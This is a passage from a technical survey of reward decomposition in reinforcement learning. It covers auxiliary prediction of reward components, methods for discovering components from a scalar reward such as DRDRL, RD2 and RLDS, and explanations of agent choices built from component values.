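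Reward components do little to solve this problem. If the only reward comes from reaching a distant goal, every component is zero until the agent gets there, and predicting several zeros adds nothing to predicting one. Components must cancel out at least partly, as they do in states A and B, to provide a signal that the total lacks.

Lyle and Rowland also found that more variety in the predictions doesn't always help. With infinitely many heads, predicting values under several policies or discount factors has the same effect on the features as a single averaged task, unless the heads start with suitably different weights. These results assume the heads' weights stay fixed, whereas real agents train them. In small tests, training the weights changed how the features developed.

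They then added several kinds of extra heads to a DQN variant playing Atari games. Random signals generally worked well in games with rare rewards, especially Montezuma's Revenge. To the researchers' surprise, these signals also helped in games with frequent rewards, though learning was unstable in Seaquest.

### Predicting the parts of the agent's own reward

Few experiments have tested reward components as purely auxiliary predictions. The cleanest test would train two agents on the same scalar reward with the same policy updates, and give only one agent heads that predict the reward components. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that SAC-D's gain on Bipedal Walker Hardcore may be an auxiliary-task effect, but they did not test this, and SAC-D's heads also determine its policy updates.

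The closest test is KataGo, a Go program that learns by playing against itself, introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). Its basic training signal is whether each game ended in a win or a loss. The player with more points wins, and most points come from owning locations on the board. KataGo's network therefore also predicts who will own each location at the end of the game and the final score difference.

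Wu explains the benefit in terms of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out what caused a result. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. The ownership predictions are wrong mainly in that corner, so training corrects the right part of the evaluation. Wu proposes as a general rule that when a target is a sum or logical combination of smaller events, predicting those events is likely to help.

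In training runs of about two days, removing the ownership and score predictions lowered KataGo's rating by 190 Elo points, from 1,329 to 1,139. With a gap of that size, the stronger version should win about three games in four. The full version reached a rating of 1,139 in about 60% of the training time.

Other parts of the experiment make this result harder to apply to reward components in general. Predicting the opponent's next move, which is not a component of the result, was worth 74 points, so some of the gain may come from having any sensible extra target. KataGo's search also uses the predicted score to prefer larger wins, so removing the score prediction could have affected more than the features. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) confirms that the ownership predictions are purely auxiliary, but Wu removed them together with the score prediction. Go also provides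 only one win-or-loss result per game. An agent that receives its summed reward at every step already has much more information, so it may gain less from the components.

Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, tested a similar idea in simulated robots. Their robots plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, and do not learn from rewards. The planner looks for actions that should lead to a state resembling an image of the goal. Success usually requires both the robot's hand and an object to be close enough to their target positions. During training, extra outputs predicted the hand and object positions from the model's features. They discarded these outputs after training, so planning worked exactly as before.

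The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Task | Success without extra predictions | Hand only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 30.1% | −1.30 | −0.40 | +5.05* |
| Insert coffee pod | 34.0% | 0.00 | +3.90* | −0.60 |
| Push a T-shaped block | 91.5% | +2.00* | +0.20 | +3.50* |
| Move a cube | 68.5% | +0.25 | +3.40* | +3.25* |
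| Stack cubes, frozen image encoder | 32.0% | +7.10* | −7.70* | +4.20* |

In the cube-moving task, success depends only on the cube's position, and predicting the hand's position made no significant difference. In the last row, predicting only the object made the robot much worse, while predicting both quantities helped. One component may have displaced information about the other, as in the one-feature network. However, Hara and Suzuki trained only one model for each condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance in training.

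The model in the last row already received the hand's position as an input, yet predicting it still helped. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which predicting depth worked significantly better than receiving a depth map as input. Evidently, a network that receives a quantity as input doesn't necessarily keep it in a useful form.

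### Choosing what to predict

Other predictions may also be more useful than predicting reward components. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (2023) compared several kinds of auxiliary prediction on five tasks with two learning algorithms. Predicting how the environment would change generally worked better than predicting the reward. The extra predictions helped most on complex tasks and made little difference on easy ones.

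Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to describe their own position, goal, current subgoal, last action and inventory in a short text. They compared this method, STRAT, with an otherwise identical PPO agent on 60 grid tasks that give a reward only on success, using ten seeds per method. Both agents solved the easiest tasks and did very poorly on the hardest. STRAT did better on every task in the second-easiest group and on almost half of those in the next group.

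In ablations on two tasks, predicting only the goal and subgoal did not help, while predicting the position and last action worked well. The goal is the same throughout a task, so it carries little information about the current state. A quantity can therefore define success without being a useful auxiliary target. In the comparison with PPO, STRAT also had information that PPO lacked, because its training labels came from the simulator and included the agent's exact position.

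Some researchers generate the prediction tasks automatically. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) increased the number of auxiliary tasks and the size of the network together. On Atari games, a linear learner using the resulting features performed comparably to established agents after only about 4 million interactions with the reward function.

Even common auxiliary tasks can hurt performance. In *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025), training the network to predict its own future features was crucial in some environments but harmful in others. The researchers suspect that it helps when the reward provides little information and interferes when the reward is already sufficient.

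*Wiring Matters* (2026) describes a more severe failure in robots that follow written instructions. An extra head learned to predict *affordances*, the ways a robot can act on the objects around it. When the head's errors also trained the main network, the robot's ability to follow instructions collapsed. The researchers stopped the head from changing the main network and passed its features to the policy through a separate connection. This protects what the main network has already learned, but the auxiliary task no longer improves the shared features, which is its usual benefit.

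## Finding a decomposition when only one scalar reward is given

In most of the methods so far, the agent received its reward components from the simulator or the designer. Sometimes it receives only their total. In an Atari game, for example, the agent receives the change in score but not the reasons for it. HRA used hand-designed components for Ms. Pac-Man, but some researchers have tried to recover components from the total instead.

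Reward data alone can't settle how to split the total. Suppose the true reward is R = R_1 + R_2. For any function f of the state and action,

R = (R_1 + f) + (R_2 − f).

The new components have the same sum as the old ones in every state, so observing only the total reward cannot distinguish the two splits. If F is the value of f under some policy, the component values under that policy become Q_1 + F and Q_2 − F, and the composite value stays the same.

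Many ways of splitting a scalar reward into components are useless. For example, every component could get an equal share of every reward, or one component could get everything (Grimm and Singh, 2019, *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*). *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives a less obvious example, in which the first component is the whole reward plus some function of the agent's position and the second is minus that function. The second component isn't zero, but it carries no information about the reward. Every method therefore needs an extra criterion for a good split, and different criteria lead to different components.

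### Components that the agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh want an agent that pursues one component to collect as little as possible of the others. Let U_i(π_j) be the value of component i under the policy that is best for component j. They look for the split that maximises

J = Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_{i≠j} U_i(π_j).

The first sum is high when each component's own policy earns a lot of that component. The second is high when the policies also collect each other's components. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and either choice earns 1 point and ends the episode.

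| Split | First sum | Second sum | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component for each side | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 2 |
| Half of every reward to each component | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0 |
| Everything to component 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 0 |

In the last row, component 2 is always zero, so its policy picks a side arbitrarily and still collects component 1's point.

A network divides the reward in each state into positive shares that add up to 1, and a separate DQN learns the best policy for each component. The algorithm repeatedly resets the simulator to the same state, follows each policy for ten steps, and adjusts the shares to increase the objective J. The method therefore works only in environments that can be reset to a chosen state.

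Training can also fail if a component loses its reward early, because its DQN then has nothing to learn from and the component may never recover. Grimm and Singh reduced this problem by giving more weight to the component with the lowest value. They also trained four splits for each experiment and kept the one with the highest J.

On a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in every corner, four components took one corner each, and two components divided the grid into halves. In the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, with two, three, five or eight components, each component generally covered its own region of the screen. This fits the paper's proof that if a component is worth much more under its own policy than under another component's, the two policies must spend their time in at least somewhat different states.

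Dividing rewards by region can differ from dividing them by cause. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and rescues divers, a designer would probably separate the points for sharks from the points for divers. The criterion also excludes many ordinary components. For example, a robot can't deliver a parcel without burning fuel, so it can't collect the delivery reward independently of the fuel penalty. Because the shares are positive, the network also can't represent a total of 1 as 3 for a delivery minus 2 for fuel.

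Grimm and Singh trained a DQN to decide at each step which component's policy to follow, instead of adding up the component values to choose actions. In Seaquest and Assault, this DQN's score rose faster than an ordinary DQN's but levelled off lower, because it could only take actions that one of the policies recommended. When the researchers changed the games to give rewards in only part of the screen, it again learned faster, and its final score was competitive.

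### Splitting the distribution of returns

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DRDRL that doesn't need a resettable simulator. It builds on Rainbow, which predicts the probabilities of 51 possible returns instead of just the average. DRDRL predicts a smaller distribution for each component and combines them by *convolution*, which gives the distribution of a sum of independent quantities:

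P(Z = v) = Σ_u P(Z_1 = u) P(Z_2 = v − u).

Suppose each of two components returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. The distribution of their total depends on how the two returns are related.

| Relationship | Total of 0 | Total of 10 | Total of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Exactly one pays out | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Both pay out or neither does | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Convolution always gives the first row. In the second row, the total is always 10. Independent returns can add up to a constant only if each is constant, so DRDRL could predict this total correctly only by mispredicting the components, for instance as exactly 5 each. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that component returns usually aren't independent, but a version that modelled the dependence performed much worse.

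DRDRL trains the combined distribution on the total reward, so the components have no targets of their own. An extra loss term encourages the components to differ. For each pair, it compares the best action for one component with the best action for the other, and favours predictions in which these two actions lead to different distributions of the total return. Lin and colleagues describe the resulting component rewards as "arbitrary" and calculate them only to illustrate what the network has learned.

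DRDRL with either two or three components performed significantly better than Rainbow in a comparison on six Atari games, including Seaquest, UpNDown, Gopher and Asterix, with three training runs per game. In Seaquest, one component was larger when the submarine surfaced to refill its oxygen and drop off divers, and the other was larger when it shot sharks. An agent that followed only the first component tended to stay near the surface, while one that followed only the second attacked sharks until it ran out of oxygen.

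It is less clear why DRDRL learned faster. Removing the term that pushes the components apart hurt performance, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the split itself helps. However, that term also changes how the network predicts the total return, so it could help for other reasons. With N components, each has only 51/N possible returns, and they also tested whether the gain came from these smaller distributions being easier to fit. Giving each component all 51 made performance worse, and they conclude that easier fitting was not the reason. But if easier fitting were the reason, one would also expect the larger distributions to perform worse.

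Zhang and colleagues avoid the independence assumption, but their agent, MD3QN, must receive the components separately. Its network outputs a set of sample vectors, each a possible combination of component returns. Training moves these samples towards the observed reward vector plus the discounted samples for the next state. They tested the agent in small mazes, including one where it could earn only one of two rewards and another where it earned both or neither. The samples closely matched the true joint distribution in each maze.

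When the utility is a known weighted sum, this information doesn't change which action is best. All three rows of the table average 10, so they are equally good unless the utility is nonlinear. Learning the joint distribution can still improve the network's features, as an auxiliary task might, although MD3QN's Atari results were mixed.

### Giving each component as few features as possible

RD2 uses a criterion closer to the idea behind factored MDPs. Each component should depend on as little of the state as possible, and no component's features should be a subset of another's. The second condition rules out a component that is always zero, because such a component needs no features and the empty set is a subset of every other set.

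For each component i, a network learns a mask, which multiplies every feature l of the state by a number m_il between 0 and 1. A second network predicts the component's reward from the masked features and the action. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- the squared difference between the observed reward and the sum of the predicted components;
- Σ_i log( Σ_l m_il ), which favours small masks;
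- −Σ_{i≠j} log( Σ_l max(0, m_il − m_jl) ), which favours masks that let through different features.

Lin and colleagues first tested RD2 on a small grid where they knew the true components. The agent gets 2 points for reaching a treasure and loses 2 for touching a moving monster. RD2 received the coordinates of the agent, treasure and monster, but only the total reward.

| Event | True treasure reward | True monster reward | Predicted treasure reward | Predicted monster reward |
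|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2 | 0 | 1.85 | 0.13 |
| Monster only | 0 | −2 | −0.14 | −1.86 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Both | 2 | −2 | 1.92 | −1.84 |

The total is 0 in both of the last two rows, but RD2 can distinguish them because its masks hide the monster from the treasure component. That component learns to predict about 2 when the agent reaches the treasure alone, so it must also predict about 2 when the monster is there. Grimm and Singh's method can't distinguish the rows because it gives each component a share of the total, so every component gets 0 in both.

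The errors also show that some ambiguity remains. In every row, one component is too high and the other too low by a similar amount, so the errors mostly cancel in the total. Both components depend on the agent's position, so a function of that position could be moved from one to the other without either needing more features. The new split would be equally good under RD2's definition.

On Atari games, RD2 masks features of the screen image. In UpNDown, where the agent drives a car, jumping on another car earns a scaled reward of 2 and reaching a flag earns 3. In the paper's examples, one component received 1.68 or 1.98 of the 2 points for cars, and the other received 2.85 or 2.78 of the 3 points for flags. In Gopher, the agent earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. Lin and colleagues describe one component as attending to the ground and the other to the gopher. But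 the ground component predicted more reward for catching a gopher (0.21 or 0.24) than for filling a hole (0.11 or 0.12).

RD2 then trains a value for each component by global bootstrapping, alongside the usual training on the total reward. It learned more slowly than Rainbow and DRDRL at first, while its components were still inaccurate, but then much faster than either. These results also come from three runs per game. One NeurIPS reviewer of *RD2* (2020) was sceptical of the large margin and the unusual choice of games (Gopher, UpNDown, Asterix and Centipede), although the researchers' reply resolved the concern about the games.

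Lin and colleagues suggest that RD2 learns faster because a reward that depends on few features has a value that also depends on few features. But the value can depend on more features than the reward, as in the ring of computers. On the treasure grid, an agent that avoids the monster may have to take a detour, so the value of the treasure component depends on the monster's position even though the treasure reward doesn't. The same reviewer made a related objection, calling the method "dynamics-blind" because it ignores how the state changes over time.

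### Language models as the source of the split

A language model can propose named components from a description of the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents trained with GRPO. Its method, RLDS, gives each type of task a researcher-written list of subtasks, such as planning a search and extracting evidence. The model being trained grades each of its own attempts from 1 to 5 on every subtask and identifies the turn that decided how each subtask went.

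If an attempt earns a total reward of R and gets the grade g_k on subtask k, that subtask's share is

r_k = R (g_k − 1) / Σ_j (g_j − 1).

The shares add up to R. For each subtask, RLDS subtracts the group's average share from each share, multiplies the result by a fixed importance weight, and applies the product mainly to the text around the decisive turn.

Suppose two attempts at a science experiment both earn a reward of 0.4. In the first, the agent collects the wrong items but reasons well, and in the second, it collects the right items but misreads the results. GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage at every token. If the grades for collecting items and reasoning are (1, 5) and (5, 1), RLDS splits the first attempt's reward into shares of 0 and 0.4, and the second's into 0.4 and 0. The group average for each component is 0.2, so before weighting, the second attempt gets an advantage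 of +0.2 for collecting items and −0.2 for reasoning.

Each share measures how well a subtask went relative to the others. With R = 1, grades of (5, 5) give each subtask a share of 0.5, but grades of (5, 3) give the first subtask 0.67. The first subtask gets more credit for equally good work because the second went worse. If the attempt earns no reward, every subtask's share is zero, even if some of them went well.

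The importance weights can also change the objective, because the weighted sum of the shares depends on how the grader allocates the reward. Terzolo and colleagues write that the environment determines the size of the reward and the grader only allocates it, but this holds only before the shares are weighted. For example, if two subtasks have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, two attempts that each earn 1 point can end up with weighted sums of 0.7 and 0.3, depending on which subtask got the good grade. In FrozenLake, a navigation game, the weights range from 0.10 to 0.35.

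With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, RLDS scored 11.5 points higher than GRPO on ScienceWorld, a set of long science tasks, and 9.8 points higher on FrozenLake. It made no clear difference on two research and question-answering tasks, where the subtask advantages varied less within each group. RLDS also has the model retry failed attempts and imitate the successful retries, so these gains don't come from the split alone. The reported uncertainty covers only the choice of test examples, not differences between training runs.

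*Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to weight the reward components rather than to split the reward into them. It starts with the components in a robot simulator's reward code and trains a separate value estimate for each. Before training, a language model writes a set of rules for calculating the weights. Every 100 training epochs, a model chooses one of these rules based on how well the robot is doing on each component. A language model also writes an extra reward.

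Across six simulated robots, the full method earned 6.48% more reward than PPO on average. Without the extra reward, the average gain calculated from the paper's results is about 4.3%, while an earlier method with a single hand-written rule gained about 1%. Changing the weights during training can therefore help even when the components stay the same, much like gradually raising the penalty for falling in SAC-D. But the method differs from PPO in both its critic and its weights, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate value estimates contributed.

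### When finer subtasks make training worse

A more detailed split isn't necessarily better. In *StructRL*, Yin, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained robots to carry out long household instructions, such as packing a lunch. A language model divides each instruction into subtasks that the simulator can check. The robot earns 2 points for finishing the whole task and up to 0.6 for each subtask, with more for faster work and nothing for subtasks done out of order.

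StructRL adds points for subtasks to the existing reward rather than splitting it. This changes the utility, so a failed attempt with many completed subtasks could receive more reward than a success with few. In practice, some robots collected intermediate rewards and then stood idle until time ran out.

The researchers varied the average number of rewarded subtasks per instruction on 16 kitchen tasks. They measured success by whether the robot completed the whole task.

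| Rewarded subtasks | 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 29 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 40.2% | 45.9% | 49.1% | 50.4% | 46.6% | 44.1% | 43.6% | 37.6% |

With 52 subtasks, the robots did worse than with no subtask rewards. A robot that matches the pace of the human demonstrations earns 0.3 points per subtask. Five subtasks therefore earn it 1.5 points, less than the reward for finishing the task, but 52 earn it 15.6, almost eight times that reward.

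Two controls support this explanation in part. With 14 subtasks, capping the total intermediate reward raised the success rate from 44.1% to 47.7%. When Yin and colleagues kept the same five subtasks but gave most of the rewards before the robot had completed each movement, success fell from 50.4% to 47.4%. Very fine subtasks therefore seem to hurt both by outweighing the real goal and by rewarding movements that don't reliably lead to it. Success was also lower with subtasks from a smaller language model (45.7%) than with those from the default model (49.1%).

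### Checking a discovered split

Faster learning doesn't show that a method has found the true components. A split can help a network learn useful features even if it assigns some rewards to the wrong component, and the extra losses and masks may help by themselves. Researchers can test the split directly by hiding components that the simulator already computes, as Lin and colleagues did with the treasure and the monster. Lunar Lander's nine components would make a harder test. For a fair comparison, researchers would also need to train the same agent on the true components, to see whether recovering them more accurately leads to faster learning.

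Interventions can expose errors in a decomposition even when nobody knows the true components. If researchers move only the monster, the predicted treasure reward should not change. If they double the points for catching a gopher and retrain the model, only the gopher component should grow. Repeated training runs should also produce similar splits. Grimm and Singh found that their method sometimes put all four corners of the grid into one component, although the low J of those runs revealed the problem.

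Explanations need more accurate components than control does. Suppose an agent prefers the road to the field by 1 point, because the road is better by 3 points for deliveries and worse by 2 for fuel. Another split could make the road worse by 1 point for deliveries and better by 2 for fuel. The total would still be 1 and the agent would behave the same, but it would appear to have taken the road to save fuel.

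Discovered components also have no names, so people have to label them by looking at when they are active. In Gopher, someone who saw only holes being filled might call RD2's first component "filling holes", although it is about twice as large when the agent catches a gopher. RLDS starts with named components, but their shares depend on how the model grades its own work. A large share for "evidence extraction" shows that the model gave that subtask a high grade relative to the others, not that extracting evidence caused the reward.

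## Explaining an agent's choice by reward component

With component values, an engineer can compare two actions reward by reward and see why the agent prefers one. The comparison makes sense only if all the values refer to the policy the agent follows. Juozapaitis and colleagues based their explanations on drQ because its values meet this condition, while those learned by local bootstrapping do not.

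### Reducing the comparison to a few reasons

A *reward difference explanation* lists how much each component contributes to a preference. If the agent prefers action a to action b in state s, the entry for component i is

Δ_i = w_i [ Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,b) ].

A positive entry is a reason for choosing a, and a negative entry is a reason for choosing b. The entries add up to the difference in composite value.

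Suppose a delivery robot prefers the road to the field. The table gives its component values, already multiplied by their weights.

| Component | Road | Field | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Collisions | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| Wheel wear | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Fuel | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Delay | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | +3 |

Long lists are hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which has two parts. The first is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The second is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every advantage in the first set necessary. For the robot, the calculation has four steps:

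1. Add up the disadvantages of the road: 6 + 1 = 7.
2. Add advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed 7. Deliveries alone give 5, while deliveries and collisions give 9, so these two form the first set.
3. Leave out the smaller of the two, which reduces the advantage to 5. This is no longer enough.
4. Add disadvantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed 5. Fuel alone gives 6, so it forms the second set.

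The robot therefore takes the road because it expects more deliveries and fewer collisions. The explanation needs both reasons, because the benefit of more deliveries would not outweigh the extra fuel use on its own. It leaves out wheel wear and delay.

If every component is needed, the short version is no shorter than the full one. If one action is better in every respect, Juozapaitis and colleagues say that both sets are empty, although their formula would strictly return the largest advantage. More than one set may also qualify. For example, if wheel wear had a difference of +4, it could replace collisions in the first set, and an arbitrary ordering of the components would decide which one the user sees. A component missing from the explanation may therefore still have been important.

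Khan, Poupart and Black introduced a similar idea in 2009 for planning in factored MDPs. Their version assumes the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out, which makes the explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the agent's own estimates of the disadvantages, because it based its choice on them. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies both kinds of explanation to adjusting video compression for virtual and augmented reality.

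### What the components showed in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface that lets an engineer step through an episode, pick two actions in any state and see both explanations. They tried it on Lunar Lander, where landing safely earns 100 points and crashing loses 100. The smaller terms for posture, speed, position and leg contact are *shaping rewards*, meant to guide the agent towards a landing.

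The shaping rewards determined almost every choice made by the drQ and Sarsa agents, the two that had learned to land. In one state close to the pad, the researchers compared firing the main engine with doing nothing. The minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of the shaping rewards for speed and distance from the pad, although the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most. They saw the same pattern at other points in the episodes. This is useful to know because the designer added the shaping rewards only as a means to a safe landing.

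The crash penalty can have a large effect on the policy as a whole even when its reward difference for one choice is small. A reward difference compares two actions for a single step, assuming the agent follows its usual policy afterward. A competent lander can usually recover from one idle step. If that step raises the chance of a crash by 0.1 percentage points, the crash component changes by only about 0.1 points, and a small change in speed can easily matter more.

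The components also exposed the positive penalty values that the Adam optimiser had caused in the agent with local bootstrapping. An engineer can recognise this numerical error without knowing the correct values, because a sum of penalties can't be positive. The composite value can't be checked this way because it can be positive or negative.

### Influence when actions are continuous

Reward differences require a second action to compare with, but a robot that outputs continuous motor forces has infinitely many alternatives. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's *influence*. Ideally, this would be how far the best action moves if the designer removes the component and trains the agent again. As this would be very expensive, they look at the direction in which a small change to the current action would increase the composite value most, and measure how much that direction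 changes without the component:

I_i = λ ‖ ∇_a Q(s,a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s,a) ‖.

Here a is the policy's chosen action, Q_¬i is the composite value without component i, ∇_a is the gradient with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. The two composite values differ only by w_i Q_i, so the formula simplifies to

I_i = λ |w_i| ‖ ∇_a Q_i(s,a) ‖.

Influence therefore depends on how steeply a component's value changes with the action, not on how large the value is. Suppose a robot chooses a motor force a between 0 and 1, and its three components have these weighted values:

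| Component | Value as a function of a | Value at a = 0.5 | Slope at a = 0.5 | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | 500 + 0.2a | 500.1 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Progress | 8a | 4.0 | 8.0 | 49% |
| Energy | −8.2a² | −2.05 | −8.2 | 50% |

Staying upright accounts for nearly all of the composite value but has almost no influence on the choice of force, because the expected reward for it is about 500 points whatever force the robot uses. The slopes of the components add up to zero at 0.5, so that is the best force. Removing the reward for staying upright would only lower the best force to 0.488, while removing the energy penalty would raise it to 1.

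The measure has a drawback when there are few components. At the best action, the components' slopes sum to zero, unless that action is at the edge of the permitted range. If there are only two components, their slopes are therefore equal and opposite, and the measure gives each 50% of the influence, whatever their relative importance. The gradient also describes only small changes, so it can miss a component whose removal would make a very different action the best one.

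Each reward component's influence is easy to follow over time. In one episode of Bipedal Walker Hardcore, forward progress had the most influence except at two points, where the falling penalty had more. At the first point, the robot was in danger of falling into a pit. After the second, the robot could no longer move forward, and the penalty's influence indicated that the robot preferred standing still to falling.

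In Lunar Lander, averaged over ten training runs, the crash penalty had a lot of influence at first and then lost it. The shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large share of the influence throughout. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found much the same with other algorithms and a different measure, so the result is less likely to be specific to one method.

### Finding and fixing faults

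MacGlashan and colleagues describe three faults that they found with component values. Only the third diagnosis needed the influence measure.

The first was a missing state feature. The researchers compared each component's predictions with the rewards the lander later received. Near the end of successful episodes, the predictions for the landing reward levelled off while the actual return kept rising. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and the agent's observations don't change during that time, so the predictions couldn't reflect how soon the reward would arrive. The researchers added an input that measured how long the lander had been motionless. They then trained new landing predictors on 2,000 episodes, with and without this input, and tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. The input reduced the typical error from 5.61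 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the actual return from 0.52 to almost 1. The test didn't measure whether the agent landed any better.

The second fault resembled the sign error that Juozapaitis and colleagues had found. After the agent had learned to land, its predictions for the crash penalty moved back and forth across zero. The researchers limited the learning target to

min( 0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s',a') )

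and added a cost for positive predictions. This kept the predictions negative but didn't improve the policy. To make the fault easier to see, they had also reduced the agent's memory from a million past steps to 20,000, so it may be less noticeable under normal conditions.

The third was the falling penalty that made agents stand still in Bipedal Walker Hardcore. Early in training, this penalty had more influence than forward progress, and the predicted and actual rewards for progress were both close to zero, so the agents were neither moving nor predicting that they would. A random policy falls far more often than it walks, so an agent learns about the penalty long before it learns that walking earns reward. Phasing in the penalty's weight gave forward progress the most influence from early on.

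SAC-D eventually learned good policies for both tasks without these repairs. MacGlashan and colleagues present the repairs as examples of how to find a fault without repeatedly changing the design and retraining. They did not compare how long engineers took with and without component values.

### Estimates and the agent's reasons

A component value is the agent's estimate, and it can be wrong even when the agent performs well. In *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to visit two places while avoiding an obstacle. Its value estimates for the obstacle component kept changing drastically long after its success rate had reached almost 100%. Stopping training at a different time could therefore have produced a different explanation for the same behaviour.

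A value near zero for the obstacle could mean that the agent hasn't learned about the penalty yet, or that it avoids the obstacle so well that it expects no penalty. For actions the agent takes, comparing predictions with actual returns can show which is true. For an action it rejects, the engineer has to force the action in a simulator, let the usual policy take over and record what happens.

An estimate can correctly explain an agent's choice even if the estimate is wrong, provided that the agent used it to choose. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, call an explanation *sound* if its weighted differences add up to the agent's preference. If an agent chooses actions by composite value, an explanation based on the components of that value is automatically sound. An explanation based on predictions that play no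 part in the choice is not, even if the predictions are accurate.

Component values learned only after training on the summed reward may not show why the agent made a choice. Suppose the household robot broke a vase instead of swerving because it overestimated the danger to the dog. Accurate component values learned later would show that swerving was safe, but they wouldn't reveal the robot's mistaken estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues note that even values learned during training may be only loosely connected to the choice if the method improves the policy mainly from observed returns.

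Explanations after training are still convenient. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains a controller that has already learned with ordinary SAC to regulate the water levels in four connected tanks. A language model rewrites the reward function's code so that it returns each component, and a second model checks the result. A simulator then shows which rewards follow from an action and when. The system chose the right explanation tool for a user's question 96.7% of the time, but this doesn't measure whether the explanations were correct.

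### What happens under other weights

Because the weights are separate from the component values, one can change them and see which action the agent would then choose. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that this doesn't show how the agent would act after retraining with the new weights, because the component values are still estimates for the old policy.

The delivery robot from the earlier example can drive slowly or fast on the road, or cross the field for 7 points. At a fuel weight of 0.5, it crosses the field, and its value for the road is based on driving slowly. The designer then lowers the fuel weight to 0.2.

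| First choice | Fuel weight 0.5 | Fuel weight 0.2, old component values | Fuel weight 0.2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 6.50 | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| Road | 5.75 | 6.62 | 7.52 |

The old component values still favour the field. But with cheaper fuel the robot should drive fast, which makes the road the better choice.

New weights can still be useful without retraining. If the component values are exact, an agent that picks the best action under the new weights in every state will score at least as well under those weights as the old policy. *Strategy Masking* (2025) uses this kind of reweighting to steer agents after training. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) applies different weights to show how tactical preferences change the ranking of a player's actions. Its component values describe how the players in the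 data behaved, so the new ranking doesn't predict how a team with those preferences would play.

### Ties between actions

If two actions have the same composite value, an agent can choose either without losing value, but the choice can change the explanation of an earlier decision. Suppose a robot can take a ferry or a bridge, with delivery and fuel weighted equally and no discounting. The ferry earns 7 delivery points and uses 4 units of fuel, for a total of 3. The bridge leads to two routes that are both worth 4, so the robot prefers the bridge, but the explanation for that preference can depend on which route it would take next.

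| Route after the bridge | Deliveries | Fuel | Deliveries compared with ferry | Fuel compared with ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Second | 10 | −6 | +3 | −2 |
| Either, at random | 8 | −4 | +1 | 0 |

The bridge is always better by 1 point, but the robot appears to choose it to save fuel in the first row and to make more deliveries despite using more fuel in the second. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, explain why random tie-breaking does not affect the choice itself under a linear utility. It moves the component values along a straight line between those of the two tied routes, and every point on that line has the same weighted sum. If the engineer uses a fixed rule for breaking ties, the component values correspond to one policy, and the engineer can report which route the explanation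 assumes.

Rietz and colleagues trained an agent that faced a near-tie of this kind. It started midway between its two targets, and the obstacle mattered mainly for the one on the left. Its component values slightly favoured a step to the right, with almost no expected penalty from the obstacle. That could mean the agent would continue to the right-hand target, or turn back after one step. When the researchers changed the state to show that the agent had already visited the right-hand target, the expected penalty rose noticeably.

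Rietz and colleagues' solution is to show the agent's current subgoal next to the explanation. A high-level controller picks one of 121 points on a grid as the subgoal, and a low-level controller with separate values for navigation and the obstacle drives there. The expected obstacle penalty for a step to the right was ten times as large when the subgoal lay behind the obstacle as when it didn't, even though the step led to the same position. This difference would be puzzling to someone who couldn't see the subgoal. But the method requires a different agent and a hand-designed hierarchy, and Rietz and colleagues did not test whether people understood the explanations better.

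### From components to events

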